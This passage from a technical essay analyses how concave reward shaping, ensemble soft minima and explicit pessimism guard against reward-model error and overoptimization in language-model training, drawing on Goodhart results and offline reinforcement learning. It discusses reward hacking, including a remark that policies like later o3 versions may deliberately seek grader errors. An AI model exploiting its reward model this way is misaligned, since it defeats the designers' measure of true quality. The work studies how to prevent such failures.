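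That property also suits Bradley-Terry rewards, whose zero point is arbitrary, but only if all members of the ensemble share the same zero. Suppose one model scores two responses at 5 and 6, and another scores them at 1 and 0. The first response has the higher minimum, 1 against 0. Adding 10 to the second model's scores changes none of its comparisons, but the second response now has the higher minimum, 6 against 5.

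Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* with a simulated robot whose designer had written a reward for grass, dirt and a target but had not thought of lava. Their method inferred a range of rewards the designer might have meant, and the robot planned for the worst of them. They tried measuring each candidate reward relative to the robot's starting state, to the average features seen in training, and to the total reward available in the environment. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and the team expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

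Uncertainty about the reward does not always lead to pessimism. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula with the opposite sign. If exp(r/β) stands for the probability that a response is optimal, averaging it over an uncertain Gaussian reward gives an effective reward of μ + s²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the value. Under the probabilistic argument behind the log-sigmoid, uncertainty lowers the chance of winning for responses that score above the reference and raises it for those that score below. If the score has a standard deviation of 1, the average chance falls from 90% to about 87% for a response 2.2 points above the reference, and rises from 10% to about 13% for one 2.2 points below.

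### What happens with a single estimate

Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and response B has an estimated reward of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With τ = 1, the pessimistic value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for A and 1.8 − 0.02 = 1.78 for B, so B ranks higher. Any increasing function of the estimate alone ranks A higher, because 2 is more than 1.8.

Shaping weakens the preference for A. If the reference scores zero, the log-sigmoid reduces A's lead from 0.2 to 0.026. With β = 0.1, training on the raw estimates multiplies A's probability relative to B's by 7.4, while training on the shaped ones multiplies it by 1.3. Pessimism instead multiplies B's probability relative to A's by 16. With the shaped reward, the choice depends mostly on the reference policy, which may or may not have produced the well-understood response more often.

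With an ensemble, the same concave function can produce a different ranking depending on whether it is applied before or after averaging the scores. Say two reward models score A at 1 and 3, and B at 1.6 and 2. Averaging the scores and then applying the log-sigmoid gives −0.127 for A and −0.153 for B, so A wins. Applying the log-sigmoid to each score and then averaging gives −0.181 for A and −0.155 for B, so B wins. A developer who already has an ensemble and a shaping function can switch between the two calculations by swapping two lines of code.

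*A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) gives a general economic theory of why the order matters. It considers someone who is unsure which of several probability models is right. This person calculates an option's expected utility under each model, applies a function φ to each result, and averages over the models. The curvature of the utility function captures dislike of ordinary risk, where the odds are known. The curvature of φ captures dislike of not knowing the odds, which at its most extreme means judging each option by its worst model. If φ is a straight line, doubt about the models matters only through its effect on the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly observe that a robot that maximizes expected reward over a distribution of reward functions behaves exactly as if it had only their mean.

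Taken literally, this theory requires the designer to average each reward model's scores over everything the policy might write before applying the curve. In practice, developers usually combine the ensemble's scores one response at a time, which is more cautious. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, and one model scores them 4 and 0 while the other scores them 0 and 4. Both models give the policy an average of 2, so its worst-case average is 2. Taking the minimum for each response first gives 0 and 0, which average to 0.

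Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot avoided lava more reliably when it chose the worst reward separately at each step than when it chose one worst reward for the entire route. They suggest that this is because the method had only a limited sample of possible rewards. Choosing at each step works if, for each type of terrain, at least one sampled reward is right, whereas choosing once for the route requires a single sampled reward that is right about every type.

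### When the score itself reveals the uncertainty

Shaping a single score can still imitate pessimism if uncertainty depends only on the score. If s²(r) is the variance at score r, the pessimistic value is r − s²(r)/(2τ). This is a function of r alone, so a designer can use it as the shaping curve. The curve is concave if the variance is convex in r, and it keeps increasing as long as the variance grows by less than 2τ per point. If the variance is the same for every response, pessimism lowers all the values equally and doesn't change the trained policy.

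The log-sigmoid has an exact interpretation of this kind. For a score r measured from the reference,

log σ(r) = r − log(1 + e^r)

The log-sigmoid of the reward equals the pessimistic value if s² = 2τ log(1 + e^r). With τ = 1, the implied standard deviation is 0.1 for a response five points below the reference, 1.2 for one that ties with it, and 3.2 for one five points above. A designer who uses the log-sigmoid purely as a guard against error is therefore assuming that the reward model's uncertainty grows with reward in a fairly specific way. With an ensemble, the designer could check whether disagreement between the members grows in the same way.

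One reason to expect the reward model's error to grow somewhat at high scores is that comparisons give little information about how far ahead a very good response is. A response with a 99% chance of beating the reference wins all of 100 comparisons about 37% of the time, and one with a 99.9% chance does so about 90% of the time. If a response wins a fraction p of n comparisons, the variance of its estimated score is roughly 1/(n·p(1 − p)). With n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 1.0 at p = 0.99.

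However, p(1 − p) is the same at 1% as at 99%, so very low scores are just as uncertain as very high ones. A pessimist who relies on this formula flattens the top of the curve and steepens the bottom, since the uncertainty makes a bad response look even worse. This is one way to justify a harsh penalty for low scores without appealing to people's values, although it requires pessimism as well as uncertainty.

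The training data for real reward models rarely includes 100 comparisons of the same response. The models score new text by its resemblance to text in that data, so their reliability also depends on how close the resemblance is. The tornado and bore-hole answers in the introduction had almost the same score but very different gold scores. A curve can only account for the average uncertainty of all the responses with a given score.

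The essay *How much do you believe your results* shows how badly this can go when reliability varies. Its example has trials of 2,000 health interventions whose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half. The best guess about an intervention's quality is 0.5 times its result in the more precise trials and 0.1 times its result in the noisier ones. A noisy result of 6 therefore suggests a quality of 0.6, while a precise result of 2 suggests 1.

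Nearly all of the highest results come from the noisy trials, but once the results are discounted, the top ten almost certainly come from the precise ones. No increasing curve could make that correction, because it would have to rank a 2 above a 6. The discounted results are the best estimates of average quality, so the discount is not a form of pessimism.

### When errors have heavier tails than true quality

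A designer who is not averse to uncertainty may still want a flatter reward if the reward model's errors produce extreme values more often than true quality does. Let r = r* + e, where the true reward r* is Gaussian with mean zero and variance v, and e is an independent error that is symmetric around zero. The designer wants to estimate the average true reward of responses that score r.

The most likely value of r* is where two pulls balance. The distribution of true rewards pulls it toward zero with strength r*/v, and the score pulls it toward r with a strength that depends on the shape of the error distribution.

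With Gaussian errors of variance w, the pull from the score is proportional to the gap between r and r*, which gives the constant fraction v/(v + w) from the introduction. This correction is linear, so it does not justify a concave curve.

Laplace errors have a density proportional to exp(−|e|/b), where b is their scale. The pull from the score is 1/b however large the gap, so the two pulls balance at r* = v/b, and a higher score can't move the estimate beyond that point. The average has the same limit, because for a very high score the probability of r* is proportional to exp(−r*²/(2v) + r*/b), which is a Gaussian with mean v/b.

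With Student-t errors, which have even heavier tails, the score influences the estimate less once the gap between them is large. A moderately high score raises the estimate, but an extremely high one is more likely to be a huge error, so the estimate falls back toward zero.

The following averages assume that true quality and error both have variance 1 and that the Student-t distribution has three degrees of freedom.

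| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.41 | 0.54 |

Statisticians know this effect from work on outliers. *Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood* (2011) cites a 1973 result by Dawid, which gives conditions under which an observation loses all its influence as it becomes more extreme, so the estimate returns to what it was without that observation. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) shows that one extreme observation can move the estimate arbitrarily far under a Gaussian model, and that a loss function with linear tails, as in the Laplace case, limits its influence. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global--local shrinkage priors* (2026) proves that in regression the estimate approaches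 a finite limit under Student-t errors but grows in proportion to the outlier under Gaussian errors.

The advice reverses when true quality has heavy tails and the errors are Gaussian. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) covers this case. If quality follows a Laplace distribution, the right discount for high scores approaches a fixed amount. If its tails are heavier still, closer to those of a Cauchy distribution, the discount disappears for the most extreme scores. So if a few responses really are outstanding and the reward model's errors are modest, the highest scores deserve more trust than the middling ones, and concave shaping discards the most valuable information.

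When flattening is justified in this way, replacing r with the expected value of r* given r is exactly right for a designer who cares only about the average true reward. It remains right after training as long as training changes the probability of a response only according to its score, as the ideal KL-regularized policy does, because the mix of good and bad responses at each score then stays the same. But actual training adjusts a network's weights and can easily favour one sort of high-scoring response over another, which changes the mix.

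An increasing curve can follow the Laplace column of the table but not the Student-t column, where the expected true reward falls from 1.34 at a score of 4 to 0.54 at a score of 8. At best, it can flatten out, which removes the incentive to raise the score from 4 to 8 but doesn't create an incentive to lower it from 8 to 4.

All three error distributions are symmetric, so the same distrust applies to very low scores. At a score of −8, the averages are −4, −1.41 and −0.54. With heavy-tailed errors, the curve should therefore be S-shaped, flat at both ends like the logistic function σ. The log-sigmoid, SFELLA and the curve that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used all stay steep at low scores. Heavy-tailed errors justify that steepness only if false low scores are much rarer than false high ones.

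### Do reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about selecting responses that score above a threshold when errors are independent of true quality. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails compared with true quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true reward back down to the average for all responses. If the errors have tails lighter than any exponential and true quality has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. Laplace errors fall on the border between the two results, which fits the way the estimate levels off in the table. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed, and shows that the score and true quality can become negatively correlated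 when the error follows a power law.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models. The smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and its scores were roughly normally distributed. The larger, with 7 billion, scored both random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Its scores for the chatbot's texts were also roughly normal, but its scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

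Light tails in the score suggest light tails in the error, because the score is the sum of true quality and error. That counts against the heavy-tail argument for shaping, as the correction for Gaussian errors is a straight line. But the evidence is limited. The samples came from random tokens and from a chatbot that wasn't being trained against this reward model, whereas overoptimization happens when training actively looks for mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. (What heavy-tailed errors do to a policy under a KL penalty is a separate result of theirs, which belongs with the discussion of KL penalties.)

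Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If true quality and error are both Gaussian with variances v and w and covariance c, the expected true reward of responses scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (v + c)/(v + w + 2c)

With v = 4 and w = 1, the fraction is 0.8 if the two are independent, 0.71 if c = 1, and 1 if c = −1. A negative covariance helps here because a response needs even higher quality to offset its error and reach the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error. If error varies more, the fraction can become negative. With v = 1, w = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so selecting for a higher score lowers the true reward on average, even without heavy tails. The correct response would be to reverse the curve so that higher scores receive lower rewards, which would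 no longer be shaping.

Their other example has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when quality is lowest. As the threshold rises, the true reward falls to its minimum rather than its average. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because a large error is then a stronger sign of low quality. So measuring the tail of the errors isn't enough to decide how much a reward should flatten. A designer would also need to know which kinds of response tend to get large errors, and can find that out only through an outside check on the true reward.

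### Ensemble members and dimensions

The soft minimum appears in work on reward model error and in work on balancing several goals. If a response has scores of 3 and 0, the soft minimum with τ = 1 is 0.64 in either case, but its meaning depends on where the scores came from.

If those scores came from two ensemble members, the members disagree about a single quantity and at least one is wrong. Better training data should bring their scores together and remove the penalty. If the scores are for helpfulness and harmlessness, both may be accurate, because a response can be helpful but only borderline safe. In that case, more data will not remove the penalty, nor should it.

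The temperature τ also has a different meaning in each case. For ensemble members it reflects how much the designer distrusts the reward models, while for dimensions it reflects how far one quality can make up for another. A designer might reasonably want a very low τ for safety and a high one for the ensemble, or the reverse. If both temperatures are the same, taking a soft minimum over the members for each dimension and then over the dimensions equals taking one soft minimum over all the scores. This treats a disagreement among the members about harmlessness exactly like a real difference between harmlessness and helpfulness.

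*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) instead applies the formula to the mix of situations a model will face. Its example is a training set with 60% safe cases and 20%, 15% and 5% at three increasing levels of danger. The adversary can change these proportions but is penalized for doing so, so the model is optimized for a mix with more dangerous cases than its training data contained. The paper notes that this does not protect against noisy annotators or a mistaken reward model, because the adversary would have to change different quantities to represent those problems.

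A designer's choices alone may not reveal why the designer is cautious. Strzalecki notes that when all the bets have unknown odds, a person who distrusts their own probabilities can make the same choices as one who trusts them but dislikes risk. Telling the two apart requires some bets with known odds. The corresponding test for concave shaping is to use a reward that is known to be correct and see whether people still prefer the balanced response.

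### False low scores

With a concave curve, a mistakenly low score changes the reward more than an equally large mistake in the other direction. Suppose an innocent chemistry answer deserves a 3 for harmlessness, but the reward model gives it −3 because it mentions a poison. The raw reward falls by 6, the log-sigmoid reward by 3, the reward under the curve used by Maura-Rivero and colleagues by 7.4, and the SFELLA reward by 20. If the reward model instead overrates the answer by the same amount and gives it a 9, the log-sigmoid reward rises by only 0.05. The log-sigmoid shrinks both errors, but the false low score still changes the reward about 60 times as much as the false high one.

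This can be defended, because optimization favors responses with false high scores. Among 1,000 equally good responses with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the top score is typically about 3.2 points too high. If a response has a false low score, the policy passes it over, which does little harm when there are plenty of other good responses. It does a lot of harm when there is only one good answer, or when the reward model systematically underrates a whole category of good answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their own method has this drawback, since a robot that avoids whatever its designer did not anticipate will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

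An ensemble is vulnerable to the same problem. If nine reward models score a response at 2 and a tenth malfunctions and scores it at −8, the mean is 1 and the soft minimum with τ = 1 is −5.7. Hahami and colleagues warn that a single low score can dominate the formula when its temperature is low.

Each additional dimension is another chance for a falsely low score. If a response's true reward is 0 on each of five dimensions, and each score has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 58% chance that at least one score is more than a point too low. The lowest of the five is on average 1.16 below the truth. A soft minimum with τ = 1 is on average at most 0.5 below the truth, which is the s²/(2τ) from the certainty equivalent.

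The shortfall affects training only because it varies between responses, and it is largest for balanced ones. A response truly worth −1 on one dimension and 3 on the other four has a lower true minimum than the balanced response above, −1 against 0. But its score on the weak dimension is nearly always the lowest, so errors on the other four hardly matter and its minimum averages −1.00, while the balanced response's averages −1.16. Noise of this size therefore gives the unbalanced response the higher reward on average, which is what designers adopt the minimum to avoid.

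The problem is smaller if we average the scores of several reward models within each dimension before taking the minimum over the dimensions. With five independent models per dimension, the balanced response's minimum is on average 0.52 below its true value. If we instead take the minimum over all 25 scores, to also guard against reward model error, it is on average 1.97 below.

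## Diminishing returns as a fact about values or as a guard against error

Designers may be unsure what people value, apart from any errors in a reward model's scores. They can represent this uncertainty by giving an agent several candidate reward functions, each with a probability, and having it maximize their weighted average. Whether the agent hedges between the candidates depends largely on whether those functions have diminishing returns. A designer can therefore use a concave curve because it describes what people want or because it guards against getting that wrong.

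### A robot with two possible rewards

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot on a row of three squares. One reward function gives a point for every turn the robot spends on the left square, and another gives a point for every turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left reward and 49.9% to the right one, and it can't learn any more about which is correct. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

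This looks like overoptimization, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points determines which reward the robot serves. Armstrong argues that even someone who cared only about the right-hand reward would have agreed to the policy beforehand. Suppose each reward is equally likely to be the more probable one. Over 100 turns, serving only the more probable reward gives each reward about 50 points in expectation. Moving back and forth between the ends gives each about 25, because the robot spends half its time on the middle square.

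The result changes if returns diminish even slightly. Armstrong sets the reward for a turn on a square at 1/(log n + 1), where n is the number of turns already spent there. The reward falls very slowly, to 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million. If both probabilities are above zero and the robot discounts the future, its best policy is still to return to both squares forever. Uneven probabilities change only how it divides its time between them. Ignoring walking time, a robot 90% sure of the left reward would spend about 3,000 turns there before a first turn on the right was worth as much as another on the left.

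Armstrong concludes that people fear overoptimization because they know their values aren't linear. Doubling friendship would not make up for losing all fun. If two small changes together leave the world as good as before, making both a million times larger will typically leave it much worse. On this view, the reward should have diminishing returns because people's values do, even if nobody doubted the reward's accuracy.

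The robot's behaviour can't confirm this, however, because the robot averages a concave function of each candidate's total, and the same calculation penalizes uncertainty about a reward. A designer with linear values who disliked being unsure of them would build the same robot. As in Strzalecki's analysis, the two designers differ only in how they choose among gambles with known odds. If both learn that the left reward is correct and must choose between 45 turns on the left for certain and an even chance of 100, the designer with diminishing returns takes the 45 and the designer with linear values takes the gamble.

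Hedging doesn't always require concave rewards. If another square gave 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right, the robot with linear rewards would go there, because the average of 0.60 is higher than 0.501. Averaging can also fail for reasons unrelated to curvature. The true reward has to be among the candidates and must not be given an unfairly low probability, which could happen if the learning method favours simple hypotheses. The candidates also need comparable scales, or the robot will pursue whichever one it can most easily raise to a huge value. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah points out that the example doesn't allow the robot to learn which reward is correct. A robot that can learn this should nearly always do so before committing.

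### Averaging candidate values or taking the worst

Armstrong's earlier essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows how cautiously an agent can act when it maximizes an ordinary average over what people might value. In its example, people care about five known variables and about 100 out of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and each variable's value is the square root of what the agent spends on it.

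An agent that maximizes the five known variables spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If all variables cost the same, an agent that maximizes the expected average of the 105 that matter raises the known ones to about 8 and the others to about 0.8. An agent that maximizes the expected value of the *lowest* of the 105 raises everything to about 1. Armstrong also makes some variables 40 times as expensive. With 40 of these, there is a 99% chance that people care about at least one, so the agent that maximizes the lowest value raises them too.

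The last agent is cautious even though it only maximizes an expected value. It takes a minimum over the things people care about because it believes that losing any of them would be very bad. An agent that takes a minimum over candidate utility functions instead judges each plan by the candidate that rates it lowest, however improbable that candidate is.

Armstrong argued against this second kind of minimum in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). In the essay, a variable is vital if nothing else counts once it goes negative. The existence of conscious minds might be one such variable. Suppose that only one of 10^24 candidates is vital. If a candidate goes negative, the average falls by one part in 10^24, which is the chance that this candidate was the vital one, but the minimum falls to zero, as if all of them were vital. If one candidate is already negative, an agent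 that maximizes the minimum would give up almost everything else of value for a tiny chance of repairing it.

The two rules hardly differ for variables that become disastrous below zero, because the losses are steep enough to make the average cautious too. Both rules apply a penalty of exp(−v), but the average multiplies it by the probability that the variable matters. If that probability is 1%, the average reaches the same penalty once the variable has fallen another 4.6 points.

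Armstrong's broader claim, which he says is not fully proven, is that any good reason for taking a minimum can be built into the average instead. If averaging would cause a problem, the designer can work out how bad it is and how much to give up to avoid it, then write that into the utility function. This works exactly for the soft minimum, which is equivalent to averaging an exponential utility. The hard minimum would need an infinitely steep exponential, and few people think any of their values works like that. Armstrong does allow that a crude rule like the minimum could be safer in practice, because people may be bad at writing down all their preferences.

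### Does averaging survive strong optimization?

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong's early essays, Abram Demski doubts that averaging solves much. The average of several slightly wrong reward functions is also slightly wrong, so strong optimization should make it fail too, perhaps a little later. Without further assumptions, optimizing the average is guaranteed to take the true utility function into account only if that function has more than half the weight.

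Suppose an agent averages over candidate utility functions, giving the true one a weight of 0.3 and its rivals a combined 0.7, with all values between 0 and 1. Plan A gives 0 by the true utility and 1 by the rivals, while plan B gives 1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.70 and 0.65, so the agent picks A, even though it is worth nothing by the true utility. Armstrong replied that the problem arises only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. Taking square roots of the values before averaging reverses the choice here, since A still gets 0.70 but B gets 0.79. But if the true utility's weight is only 0.1, the agent picks A again, by 0.90 to 0.74. The agent is sure to avoid plans that give zero by a candidate with a very small weight only if the curve falls without limit near zero, as a logarithm does.

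No curve helps if the true utility isn't on the list. Demski considers it unrealistic to assume that it is, because the world is more complicated than any model an agent could hold. The *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, agrees that averaging is the best an agent can do with ideal beliefs. But an agent with estimated beliefs is again maximizing a proxy, and if it is given beliefs about those beliefs, the same problem recurs with the new ones. In the report's toy example, scores track true value for safe actions but not for unsafe ones, and the expected true value falls at the most extreme scores.

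This weakens Armstrong's claim in practice, because a designer can build a reason for caution into the average only after thinking of it. But it doesn't make the minimum better, since the minimum is taken over the same list and has the same omissions.

### Is an optimizer an opponent?

A reader's reply to Armstrong's 2021 essay describes a case where averaging does fail. An opponent has a limited number of landmines to place along the routes a vehicle might take. If there are two roads and one mine, a driver who thinks the odds are even might as well always take the shorter road, and an opponent who expects this will mine it. A driver who tosses a coin meets the mine only half the time, whatever the opponent does. The worst-case calculation has to cover the driver's whole policy to show this, because both roads are equally bad in the worst case when judged one at a time, which makes the coin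 seem useless. Demski likewise argues that errors chosen by an adversary call for randomization. When a reader asked whether the model with 1,005 variables could deal with adversarial agents, Armstrong answered that it didn't really.

In ordinary training, nobody chooses where the reward model makes errors. Developers usually freeze the reward model before the policy starts to learn from it. Searching for high scores still favours overrated responses, as the *AISC team report* also shows, but this does much less damage than an opponent could.

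If 1,000 responses have true quality and errors that are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1, the top score is typically about 4.6, half from quality and half from error. The chosen response is therefore still 2.3 points better than average. An opponent who could choose each error, up to 3.3 points in either direction, could make the *worst* response score highest, since the worst is typically 3.2 points below average and the best 3.2 above.

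Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also distinguish an agent working directly against the true reward from one maximizing an arbitrary reward, and note that the first could do far worse. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed outcome-based reward causes a catastrophe unless that reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and an agent of suitably limited capability is useful. A concave function of an outcome-based reward is still an outcome-based reward, and it adds at most the little information that went into choosing the function.

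An optimizer acts more like an opponent in some circumstances than in others. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper's output is its training signal, and the likelihood also depends on the system's ability. A reward model is such a helper. A policy that can predict its grader, as the later versions of o3 seemed to, may look for errors deliberately instead of stumbling on them. Even so, it is optimizing for a high score, not for harm. Worst-case reasoning is therefore too pessimistic where good answers are easier to find than errors in the reward model, and may be about right where they aren't.

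Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the opponent literally. Their adversary may choose any true reward that has a given correlation κ with the learned reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 there, the worst case for a policy π is

κ · E_π[r] − √(1 − κ²) · √(χ² − E_π[r]²)

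Here χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average squared density ratio under the reference policy, minus 1. With κ = 0.8, a policy that raises the average score by 1 and has χ² = 3 has a worst-case gain of 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. If the policy does things the reference policy never does, nothing restricts the adversary and the worst case has no lower limit. The penalty depends on how far the policy moves as well as on its score, so a designer who fears an adversary has more reason to limit movement than to make the reward concave.

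### Values that the reward leaves out

Armstrong and Demski agree that averaging can't protect a variable that nobody included. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model what happens to such variables in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). People care about L attributes of the world, the agent's reward covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. Their first theorem shows that if the reward is continuous and strictly increasing in the measured attributes, and optimization converges, every unmeasured attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could increase its reward by lowering an unmeasured attribute further and using the freed resources to raise a measured one.

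Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement. These two start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

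Shaping doesn't change the final outcome. If the reward is log(1 + revenue) + log(1 + engagement), the optimum is still 7.1 for each and zero for the other attributes. Concavity discourages sacrificing revenue for engagement or the reverse, but more of either always raises the reward, and diversity adds nothing to it. The theorem doesn't apply to a hard cap, because a capped reward isn't strictly increasing. If both measured attributes are capped at 5, the system can't increase its reward by sacrificing the others once it reaches the cap, but it isn't rewarded for maintaining them either.

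A smooth curve can at least delay the damage if training penalizes moving away from the starting policy. At a raw score of 5, the logarithm rewards another point only a sixth as much as the raw score does, so training stops sooner. Developers could also achieve this by giving the raw score less weight relative to the KL penalty.

Diminishing returns in people's real values make the problem worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that they help guarantee that optimizing an incomplete reward eventually causes an arbitrarily large loss of value, provided the neglected attributes can fall far enough. Suppose two attributes must add up to 10. If their value is their sum, moving from (5, 5) to (15, −5) leaves it unchanged. If it is −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂), the same move takes it from about −0.01 to −148. Armstrong's point about friendship and fun holds here too, but the concave function now has to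 cover attributes that the reward doesn't contain.

Their first remedy is to stop the agent from changing unmeasured attributes, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Their second is to keep revising the reward, before the agent has moved far, so that it covers whatever people currently care about most at the margin.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, find one way saturation can help. In their model, the reward drives a share λ of the agent's behaviour, and the designer's true values, which the agent has partly absorbed, drive the rest. An unmeasured dimension gets 1 − λ of its proper weight. A measured dimension gets that share plus λ times the ratio of the reward's slope to the dimension's true value. With λ = 0.5 and a slope equal to the true value, the weights are 0.5 and 1. If saturation cuts the slope to 1% of the true value, they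 become 0.5 and 0.505, and the imbalance nearly disappears. This works only because the agent already cares about the unmeasured dimension. As λ approaches 1, the weight on that dimension goes to zero with or without saturation.

### Doubt about what the designer forgot

Inverse Reward Design, the method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for the robot that encountered lava, tries to recover uncertainty about what the designer left out. It treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, assuming that designers write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. The training map has only dirt, grass and a target. Intended rewards that penalise, ignore or reward contact with lava would all have led to the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer one over another.

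If these possibilities balance out, a robot that maximizes their average treats lava as harmless and drives through it, while a robot that plans for the worst of them goes around it. When lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to another, this second robot still avoids it by heading for a target that both sensors recognize. By Armstrong's argument, a robot that averages a steeply concave function of the candidate rewards would also avoid lava.

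As with ensemble members that don't share a zero, the planner's worst case depends on a reference point. Suppose action A beats action B by 2 points under one candidate reward and loses by 1 point under another. If the planner sets B to zero under both candidates, A's worst case is −1 and B wins. If it sets A to zero, B's worst case is −2 and A wins. The reference option wins unless some alternative is better under every candidate. If the reference is the robot's starting state, the robot therefore tends to stay there when it is very unsure about the reward. Averaging the candidates avoids this bias because A leads by half a point with either reference.

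The choice of reference determines what counts as a loss, and a designer can't work out the right reference from uncertainty alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for asking the designer follow-up questions.

### Balance as a goal in itself

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, base their case for concave curves on the nature of human values. Moral systems, laws and bodily needs all involve several goals that don't reduce to one. If an agent has separate objectives for happiness and autonomy, each can limit how far the agent goes in pursuing the other. An agent that cared only about happiness might shut people in a comfortable cage, which would be a loss on the autonomy objective. If the two scores were simply added, enough happiness could still outweigh that loss. A curve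 that magnifies losses, such as SFELLA, makes this much harder.

This approach can only protect objectives someone has listed. The three authors leave open how to put the objectives on comparable scales and where to set each one's zero point. With many objectives and harsh penalties for losses, an agent may never act, because almost any action would harm at least one objective. They suggest this might be a good time for the agent to ask a person.

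Another of their open questions is how to combine unbounded objectives with homeostatic ones. In homeostasis, a living body keeps quantities such as temperature and hydration within a healthy range. Extra money or stored food can remain useful, though each addition helps less, because people can save it for later. Too much heat, however, is as harmful as too little. A homeostatic reward therefore peaks at a target and falls on both sides, as −(v − target)² does. It is concave but does not always increase, so an agent above the target gains reward by returning to it and has no reason to keep gathering resources for that objective.

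Very heavy-tailed errors could also justify a curve that falls at the top, as the Student-t example showed, but where the peak belongs depends on the reason for the fall. If too much of a quality is bad for people, the peak belongs at the amount they want and should stay there as the reward model improves. If very high scores are merely suspicious, the peak should move up as better data make those scores more trustworthy.

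## Explicit pessimism: offline reinforcement learning and reward model ensembles

A designer who shapes a single score can judge how far to trust it only from the score itself. Explicit pessimism adds a second number, an estimate of how uncertain the score is. The theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm must find a good policy from a fixed set of records and can't try new actions. Developers who train against a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons are in much the same position.

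### Why fixed data favour rarely tried options

The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. Suppose machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 0, and the payouts of each have a standard deviation of 1. The records contain 100 plays of A and one play of B, so the standard error of the recorded average is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Someone who picks the machine with the higher recorded average will pick B about 16% of the time, nearly always because its only play happened to go well.

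This gets much worse as the number of rarely tried options grows. With 20 machines like B, each played once, at least one looks better than A about 97% of the time.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. Each recorded average is an unbiased estimate, so the errors would average out if the gambler chose a machine before looking at the records. But a gambler who chooses by the records is more likely to pick a machine whose average is too high, and that error can be larger when there is less data on the machine. A language model's possible responses are like a huge number of machines, almost all of them never played, though a reward model can generalize from similar responses.

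The pessimistic remedy subtracts a margin from each estimate, with a larger margin when there is less data. A margin of two standard errors lowers A's estimate by 0.2 points and B's by 2. The chance of picking B falls from 16% to 0.3%. With 20 machines like B, the chance of picking one of them falls from 97% to about 5%.

Pessimism does worse if the rarely tried machine is actually better. If B's true payout is 2, a gambler who trusts the averages picks it 84% of the time, but the pessimist picks it only 21% of the time. An algorithm that can keep playing should add the margin instead of subtracting it, since further plays will soon show whether an uncertain machine is any good. Jin and colleagues' penalty is this exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

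### What the subtraction guarantees

The argument for pessimism is that it limits the loss even when the data are very uneven. Let r(a) be the estimated reward of option a and r*(a) its true reward. Let Γ(a) be a margin wide enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its margin of the truth. If a* is the best option and the pessimist picks â, the option with the highest r(a) − Γ(a), then

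r*(â) ≥ r(â) − Γ(â) ≥ r(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ r*(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

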